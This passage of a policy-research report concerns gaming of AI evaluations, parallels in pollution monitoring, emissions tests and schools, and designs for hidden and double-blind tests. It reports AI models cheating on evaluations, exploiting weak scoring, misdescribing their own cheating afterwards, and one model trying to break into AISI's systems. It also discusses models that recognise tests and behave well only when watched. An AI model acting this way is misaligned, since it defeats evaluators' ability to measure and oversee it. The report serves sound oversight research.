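Most of these rates are too low to change a result. The 4.8% rate could matter under a law that limits dangerous capabilities. If the law allows a model to solve at most 20% of the hacking tasks, a model that truly solves 17% would score about 22% and fail.

The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* later counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so its rates are not comparable with CAISI's. Models had to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system without leaving the permitted area or breaking stated rules, and a language model reviewed each run for violations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for 475 runs of each of the five models as 14.1% for GPT-5.4,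 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

AISI found no sign that more capable models cheat more, and it attributes the differences between models to how developers train them. Its cheating rates are lower bounds, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. AISI also reads the transcripts of its published evaluations by hand, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. One attempt reached outside the test after a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

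When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and sometimes said that the rules had allowed it, so asking them could not replace watching what they did. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, low cheating rates in obvious traps may partly measure how well a model recognises them. In peralice's results, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the tasks built to tempt it, but it still exploited weak scoring in an ordinary programming test, and peralice judges that it does so about as often as the earlier Opus 5.5.

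Secret items are a good defence against looking up answers, since nobody can post a walkthrough of a challenge they have never seen. For tasks taken from public code, like those in SWE-bench Verified, the agency also has to block the model's internet access. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline and limits models in hacking tests to software packages and approved sites.

Keeping a test secret from developers does not stop a model from exploiting bad scoring, because the model finds the flaw while taking the test. The agency has to fix the scoring and state the rules. CAISI now tells models in CVE-Bench that crashing the server without using the specified vulnerability counts as a failure. It also suggests adding scoring checks that the model cannot see, which may expose a program written only to pass the visible ones.

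Public transcripts let outsiders measure how much such flaws affect results. When users discovered that models could find fixes in the version history of SWE-bench tasks, they reviewed the transcripts to see how much this had changed the rankings. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and holding back the rest, so outsiders can look for cheating without seeing the whole test.

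## Field studies of secret and random checks outside AI

Decades of gaming in environmental regulation and schools show how people respond when they know what an examiner will check. American counties had cleaner air on days when pollution monitors ran, and Volkswagen sold cars that recognised the official emissions test. A trial in India made auditors much more honest by assigning them at random and checking their work, but a related trial found that random factory inspections achieved little. In American schools, scores rose much faster on tests with consequences than on tests without them, though researchers disagree about how much of the difference came from teaching to the test.

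### Air monitors with a published calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particle pollution. The agency estimates that a monitor costs about $41,000 a year if it runs every day and $21,000 if it runs every sixth day, so many run only every sixth day. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects.

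Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the other five days. The air around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when it had been far below.

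Several comparisons suggest that the monitoring caused this pattern. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the sites that monitored every sixth day closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days, which eliminated the gap. Pollution hardly changed on the other days, so people had been cutting it on monitoring days rather than moving it to other days.

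Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of this, because factories seldom know last month's readings. Local agencies were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. But that amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which use only about 60% of their capacity and can easily postpone work. Coal power plants often run around the clock and can't postpone work as easily.

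The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air, so the gap at ground level may be different. Even a small gap matters near a legal limit. If a county averages 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre on monitored days and 7% more on the other days, its true average is about 15.3. That is above the annual limit of 15, but the county passes because only the monitored days count.

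Zou doubts that the obvious remedy, a random schedule, would be practical. Staff have to visit each site to collect the filters, so somebody must know the dates in advance, and local governments could pass them on. More frequent monitoring may be simpler. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance.

AI developers resemble the wood manufacturers more than the power plants, because they can change their behaviour quickly and easily. If an agency announced that it would test a chatbot in the first week of March, the company could switch on a stricter filter for that week. Doubling the number of announced weeks might not help much, since the company could easily do the same each time. The dates would have to be unpredictable, and few people at the agency should know them.

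Even unpredictable checks can fail if the regulated party controls the measuring equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs that local operators strategically shut them down, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI agency that relies on a developer's own logs would need to treat missing records as a warning sign.

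### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to report what the factory wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

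The trial covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
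- In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

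Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audits. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions. They did so because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest measurement changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty, as in the economic theory of deterrence.

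The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements, because the same factories received all of them together. Bonuses for accuracy started a year later, which gives some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The bonuses were not assigned at random, though, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped, because auditors reported more accurately at factories in the old system if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

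Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent results. The researchers also warn that the effects might weaken after two years if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

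Laws that let AI developers hire their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest. An agency could instead assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second laboratory rerun a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator falsified five results, the laboratory would have a 67% chance of rerunning at least one. Rerunning tests works for a fixed test if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. It works less well for adaptive red-teaming, where two honest teams can easily disagree.

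### Random inspections that achieved little

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator itself inspected factories. The trial covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for some of them and chose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly more than the others.

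This is probably because random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the inspectors chose. When inspectors could choose, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In the researchers' economic model, a targeted inspection reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution.

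The two trials are compatible because they randomised different things. In the audit trial, random assignment kept factories from choosing a lenient auditor, and random repeat measurements kept auditors from knowing which readings they could safely falsify. In the inspection trial, inspections were assigned at random instead of being guided by the inspectors' knowledge of where the problems were.

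An AI agency should therefore be careful about spreading its checks evenly. If it tests 100 categories of hazard and has reason to suspect that a model is weak in ten, it could spend most of its budget on those ten and the rest on a random sample of the other 90. The random checks could reveal weaknesses the agency had not suspected, and would leave developers unsure which categories they could neglect.

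### Volkswagen and the fixed emissions test

American regulators measure a car's emissions while its wheels turn on rollers. One standard test follows a fixed pattern of speeds that covers 11 miles in 1,877 seconds. The pattern is public, so independent laboratories can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same conditions. The public pattern also allowed Volkswagen to write software that recognised the test.

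In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed this software from engine-control programs and technical documents, many of which car enthusiasts had traded online. If temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range when the engine started, the software kept the car in its cleaner mode in case a test was under way. It then compared the distance travelled at each moment with an upper and a lower limit for each known test, and ruled out a test if the car went outside its limits. Once it had ruled out every known test, the software switched to a mode that polluted more.

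Later versions of the software added looser patterns that fitted many tests, but ruled them out if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, presumably because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to steer. Mistaking ordinary driving for a test merely kept emissions low for longer, so the software only had to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving.

Road tests of diesel cars found high emissions that tests on rollers had missed. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both had emitted about half the limit or less on rollers. WVU Today's *WVU study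 found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit except in the hills, so diesels could emit much less in ordinary driving than the two Volkswagens did.

Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and high emissions alone did not prove that the software was cheating. But the result led regulators to investigate, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. The road study was also cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put its funding at about $69,000, while the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

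Other companies' diesel cars also did better in the laboratory than on the road. After the Volkswagen case, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. These cars did not necessarily all have software like Volkswagen's, because engineers can also design a car to be clean at the temperatures and speeds of the official test without making it detect the test. Similarly, an AI model could do well on a test because it recognises the test or because its training fits the test's format.

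European officials were already working on a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014), a study by the research organisation that had commissioned the American road tests, covered 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Most of its European data came from members of the group drafting the new rules. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment on board. The rules set ranges for speed, temperature and hills but do not fix the exact route.

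These road tests narrowed the gap without closing it. The rules first allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, then 1.43 times, partly because portable equipment is less precise. In roadside measurements since then, diesels approved under the new rules have emitted much less than earlier ones. The road test probably explains much of the drop, but better catalysts and the fear of another scandal may have helped too. A manufacturer could still neglect emissions in conditions outside the test's permitted ranges, such as very cold weather.

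For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is an audit through ordinary customer accounts. The audit has to include convincing signs of real use, because a model could follow the same rule as Volkswagen's software and behave well unless it was confident that nobody was testing it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so fines for fraud would not deter it.

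The cause is also harder to find inside a language model. Once Contag and colleagues knew how Volkswagen's software worked, they wrote a program that found possible cheating code in 406 of 926 engine-control files. A language model's weights contain nothing comparable to the list of speeds and steering angles in the car software.

### School scores that rose too fast

Schools provide the longest record of teaching to the test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, which scored about half a year lower than classes had when the district still used it. Teachers and pupils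 had apparently become better at whichever test was in use without becoming better at mathematics.

If scores drop when an agency rotates in a new AI test, the old scores may have been inflated. But the agency could trust inflated scores again if it treats the later recovery as real progress. It can avoid this by occasionally running the retired test on new models, as long as developers have stopped training for it.

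Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared score gains on two tests over the same years. Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on the state test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, had no consequences for schools. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the NAEP. In mathematics, the state gains were about four times the NAEP gains.

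NAEP serves here as an audit test, meaning a test of similar skills that nobody has a reason to train for. Some of the difference could arise because the two tests cover different material, although Kentucky had partly modelled its test on NAEP. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP because it does not count, but that would lower their scores every year and would hide a gain only if their effort was falling over time.

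*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2005) instead blames lax security for inflated scores. In 1987, the physician John Cannell found that every American state was reporting elementary school scores above the national average. Many schools were reusing the same commercial test for years, and teachers could see the questions in advance. Phelps points out that scores were inflated even on tests with few consequences, and argues that high-stakes tests with tight security and fresh questions do not have this problem. He also objects that the 1991 study did not name its district or tests, so nobody can check how secure they were.

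In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns and unusual jumps in scores in Chicago, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This seems too rare to explain gains like Kentucky's. Even if cheating raised scores in 5% of classrooms by a full standard deviation, the overall average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. But Phelps's argument also covers teachers who saw the questions and taught the answers without altering any answer sheets, which is much harder to detect.

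The Kentucky comparison cannot settle the dispute, because leaked questions and narrow teaching would both raise state scores without raising NAEP scores. An AI agency could separate the two explanations by asking new questions in both the old format and a different one. Suppose a chatbot refuses 96% of the dangerous questions in last year's test, 95% of new questions in the same format, and 80% of new requests spread over a long conversation. Leaked questions can then explain very little of its good score, and better secrecy would not solve the problem. If it also refused only 80% of the new questions in the old format, a leak would be the more likely explanation.

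### Few firms and unequal expertise

The pollution studies could measure modest effects because they covered hundreds of sites or factories, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Suppose an agency assigns five of ten developers to random audits, and four of those five comply, compared with two of the other five. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in favour of audits about a quarter of the time. The agency could get more data by randomising over products, hazards or dates, but a company that expects an audit of one product may change its others too.

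A small market also makes random assignment of evaluators less useful. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only three organisations can test advanced models, a developer can be on good terms with all of them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a related problem in China, where cities do not choose the firms that run their air monitoring stations. Some cities later signed other contracts with their assigned firm, and air pollution clearly dropped around the time of signing. An AI agency would have to restrict what else an evaluator may sell to the companies it tests.

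Environmental inspectors also have an easier technical task. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same standard methods. An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than the agency does, and the two may not agree on how to measure the danger. A repeat test can show that an evaluator misreported a refusal rate, but if both laboratories use the same poor questions, their results will agree and still provide little evidence about safety.

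## Case reports: hidden test sets run by AI evaluators

Several organisations already run hidden tests of AI models, mostly as voluntary benchmarks, and their most serious known failures did not involve stolen questions. The mathematics test FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its questions for about a year and a half. Almost no outsiders could see the questions, and one of the companies being tested owned most of them. Secure enclaves can keep questions from developers without giving testers the model's weights, but the questions may still be flawed. Google took part in a pilot of this method in August 2026.

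### Four hidden tests compared

| Scheme | Who holds the items | Who pays | What outsiders can see | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | NIST | US government | Protocols, error rates for each product, studies of demographic bias | No reported failure, but nobody outside can inspect the images |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Scale AI, which also sells training data to developers | Rankings, broad task categories, a description of the method | Conflict of interest, and no outside check of the items |
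| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and, for most items, OpenAI | OpenAI | Scores, methods and 12 problems | Late disclosure of OpenAI's role, and errors in 42% of problems |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies | Hazard categories and practice prompts | No reported failure, but little outside evidence about the items |

NIST has the simplest arrangement. Companies submit their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it often keeps secret even after the test ends. The photographs never reach a company's servers, so no company can log them. NIST then publishes how often each product makes a false match (linking photographs of two different people) or a false non-match (failing to link two photographs of the same person). Truong and colleagues attribute the test's good reputation to NIST's lack of a commercial stake, its openness to any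 vendor and researchers' scrutiny of its methods. NIST also has an easier job than a safety agency, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while experts can disagree about whether an answer on chemistry is dangerous.

SEAL is a set of private leaderboards for language models run by Scale AI. Experts write the questions, and Scale AI excludes models that may already have seen the questions through an API. Applied strictly, this rule would require new questions for each later model from the same developer. Scale AI also has a conflict of interest, because it sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. As Truong and colleagues point out, that data may contain the same patterns as the test, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage even if nobody leaked a question. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing both the training data and the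 test.

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, has practice and confidential sets, plus a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. The suppliers of these prompts work under strict non-disclosure terms. Working groups define the hazards and decide what counts as a violation, but most of their members don't see the prompts, so few people could leak them. A reserve like this helps testers check whether a model was trained on the confidential prompts. However, a reserve prompt is no longer unseen once the tester has sent it through a developer's API.

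### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath test in November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had helped create hundreds of unpublished problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one correctly, and a program can check them. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

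OpenAI had commissioned the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and has access to most of their solutions. The contract let Epoch AI test any developer's models and publish the results, but Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI allowed Epoch AI to reveal its involvement shortly before announcing its model o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as the sponsor, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

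OpenAI advertised o3 by reporting a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer quotes a post by Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who confirmed that OpenAI had the problems and had run the test itself. Epoch AI had not yet verified the score.

Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and it later admitted that it should have been more open with them. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and one reader replied that it should get the agreement in writing.

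Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This seems too strong for the scores of other companies' models, since those companies did not have the solutions. There is also no proof that OpenAI trained on the problems, and its staff denied it. But outsiders could not check the denial, and a regulator could hardly license a product based on a verbal promise.

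### The holdout created in response

Epoch AI responded with a holdout set of 50 randomly chosen problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its clarification, so it came too late to check o3's December score.

Epoch AI has since compared later models' scores on the two groups of problems. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier, where OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also covers the three easier tiers, where OpenAI has the solutions to 237 problems but only the statements of the other 53.

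| Model and tier | Score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest tier | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, hardest tier | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, easier tiers | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and no statistically significant differences in GPT-5.4 Pro's. But the holdout is too small to rule out moderate inflation. In the easier tiers, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true inflation could be zero or more than 20 points. To detect a gap of five points, Epoch AI would need about 800 problems in each group. In the hardest tier, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some inflation.

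Withholding only the solutions also gives less protection as models improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the easier tiers in June 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected the test. A developer that has the problem statements can now get most of the answers by asking a strong model. Epoch AI also had to run GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of problems with the API, so even the 20 held-out problems in the hardest tier passed through OpenAI's servers.

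### Errors that outsiders could not find

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that experts had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be cautious.

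Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350 had errors. All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar.

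The early reviews probably missed so many errors because the problems are hard. A reviewer who would need days to solve a problem may only check that the written solution looks plausible. By 2026, AI models could solve many of the problems, so looking for mistakes took much less work.

Outsiders might have found some of the errors sooner if they could have read the problems. They did find one in the few examples Epoch AI had published. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first example contained a formula that made no sense. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake, which Epoch AI corrected, but objected to calling the whole problem nonsense.

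Anyone can check a public test in this way. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two university researchers ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a public test released in 2020. They found 63 wrong answer keys, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct. Errors can therefore survive for years in public tests too. But the researchers did not need permission from a company whose models were being ranked, which an outside reviewer of FrontierMath would have needed.

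Errors like these would matter much more in a mandated test. Suppose a law had required a score of 60% on the original FrontierMath. If the right answer to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% and failed. As with a secret version of SWE-bench Verified, the developer would have struggled to prove the test wrong.

Errors in an answer key can help reveal a leak. FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, so a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key, unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author. An agency that finds an error in its key should search its old test records for the same wrong answer.

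The agency could also pay outside experts to solve a random sample of hidden questions without seeing the answer key. Experts who correctly solved 30 FrontierMath problems this way would almost certainly have found at least six errors. Koyejo and Truong, two of the researchers behind the proposal for private content, already look for faulty test items. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes their hope of working with the organisations that run benchmarks to correct or remove these items. Stewart (2026) announced a similar Epoch AI programme, Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief*. Reviewers of hidden tests would need access to the items, and a law could require the examiner to give it to them in confidence.

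Outside experts may also notice when a secret problem is not as new as it looks. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

### Chatbot Arena and the missing results

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, because its users write the prompts and vote on the replies. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) counted 27 private model variants from Meta, which published only the best result, so part of Meta's score may have been luck.

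Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Even if each score was correct, no single product could achieve all of them.

Truong and colleagues conclude that a test should hide its scoring formula and reporting rules as well as its questions. Hiding the formula might make it harder to tune a model for voters' tastes, but it would not have stopped Meta from picking the best of 27 results. To prevent that, the organisers would have had to limit private attempts or publish all the scores. They would also have to treat developers equally. According to Truong and colleagues, Chatbot Arena showed the leading companies' models to voters more often than models with public weights and kept them in the ranking for longer.

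### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues want a test's design to be public, even if its content is private, so that outsiders can judge whether it measures what its name suggests. They add that this makes it harder for an examiner to favour paying clients. They concede that none of the five tests they studied fits the proposal perfectly.

FrontierMath was not one of the five, but it came close to the recommended arrangement. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems secret and published how mathematicians wrote and reviewed them and how its software scored the answers. Yet readers could not check its published estimate that one problem in 20 contained an error, and they learnt only later who owned the problems. Besides publishing the design, an examiner therefore has to reveal who paid for the items and who can read them, and let somebody independent inspect them.

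The SAT college admission test has better safeguards. Its owner publishes studies that compare scores with later college grades, and outside specialists regularly review how individual questions perform. An AI agency could arrange similar reviews, but it would struggle to find an equivalent of college grades. For a refusal test, the closest equivalent would be how often models that passed give customers dangerous answers, and the developers hold the data needed to measure that.

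It can also be hard to tell whether a design is public. Truong and colleagues describe SEAL's methodology as transparent but rate its design as one of the least public, because Scale AI reveals only broad task categories. Leaderboard readers may know that experts wrote the questions but not which skills a high score reflects.

### Secrets on both sides

NIST can keep its photographs secret because companies let it run their software. Developers of the leading language models seldom allow this, because the models' weights are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if stolen. Testers therefore have to send the questions to the developers.

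Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They write *P*_M for the information the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_E for the information the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these two sets overlap. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, *P*_E, also overlaps with what the owner needs from the evaluator, *R*_M. In the chemistry example, the weights are in the first overlap and the questions are in the second.

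The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used only a "semi-private" set of questions to evaluate o3. Bucknall and colleagues explain that running a model through its developer's API would have put the fully secret set at risk. Leaked questions from tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could inflate scores and may also help an attacker.

Developers have secrets besides the weights. An evaluator may want a version without safety training, to see the most harm the model could do, but the developer will not want that version to circulate. The evaluator also needs to know that the version it tests is the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

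### How a double-blind test works

In a double-blind test, the developer doesn't see the questions and the tester doesn't see the weights. Trask and colleagues do this with a secure enclave. If the chemistry agency and a developer rent one from a cloud company, they don't have to trust that company, as long as it doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only unreadable data. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the temporary key.

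The next step is measurement. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the testing program. If somebody had added a program that copied the questions, at least one hash would change.

The chip then signs a report that contains all the hashes, a step called attestation. The agency and the developer each supply a random number for the chip to include, which proves that the report is new. They compare the hashes with the values they expect, which they can know only if the source code always produces the same program, whoever builds it. The agency can build the program itself or rely on somebody it trusts, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The two sides send in the questions and the weights, over encrypted connections, only after every hash matches.

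The developer and the agency must still both approve the code that will use the weights and the questions before any of it runs. Each has reason to inspect the other's code, since the developer's could copy the questions and the agency's could copy the weights. But both may contain trade secrets, so each side uploads its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

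The enclave then runs the questions on the model and releases the results to whoever the two sides have chosen. They could agree, for example, that the agency gets every reply while the developer gets only a pass or a fail. Whoever rented the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.

### The pilots

In the first pilot, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's safety institute ran GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so no real secrets were involved. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot showed what security and other features the system still lacked. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that manages the uploads and approvals.

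In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which both sides had something to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts from AILuminate's reserve on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's replies, and its staff scored the replies. In a separate test, Singapore's safety institute used its own secret prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. It could do so without showing the prompts to a foreign company, an arrangement that may eventually help states recognise each other's results.

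Trask and colleagues do not report any scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety. Half of them work for Google, and they describe no attempt by outsiders to break the protection, but they are open about its weaknesses.

One weakness was that AVERI could not inspect all of the developer's code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Gemini uses some of Google's own software, and the engineers decided that rewriting it with open-source parts would take too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it had to rely partly on trust in Google for that part of the code.

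Google also had too many roles. It owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave should protect the questions even from the company that owns the machine, but that protection is weaker if the same company confirms that the machine is genuine. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system, because building it required Google's private signing keys. For a mandated test, an agency could insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result and verify the chips' signatures itself.

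Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing, which encryption slows by less than 5%. An agency that tests 20 models a year would need standard contracts and a standard way to connect models to avoid repeating this work for each developer.

The largest models also need many machines. The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so storing the weights alone would require at least 13 of these processors. The agency would have to verify every machine and encrypt the connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next.

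Even a perfect enclave would not prove that the developer had submitted the model it sells. The agency could record a hash of the tested weights as a version number, but it would still need to check which weights customers are using. For example, it could compare the tested model's replies with the replies it gets through ordinary customer accounts.

An enclave also doesn't improve the questions. If Epoch AI had run FrontierMath in one, OpenAI would not have needed to see the problems, but 147 of them would still have had errors. Developers might have been even less likely to notice, because they would have seen neither the problems nor their own models' answers. But an enclave could help outsiders look for errors. Without seeing any of the hidden questions, an independent researcher could submit a program that runs several models on them and counts how often the models agree on an answer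 that differs from the key. If the count was high, the agency would have to review its answer key before failing anyone.

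## Case reports: tests held by governments

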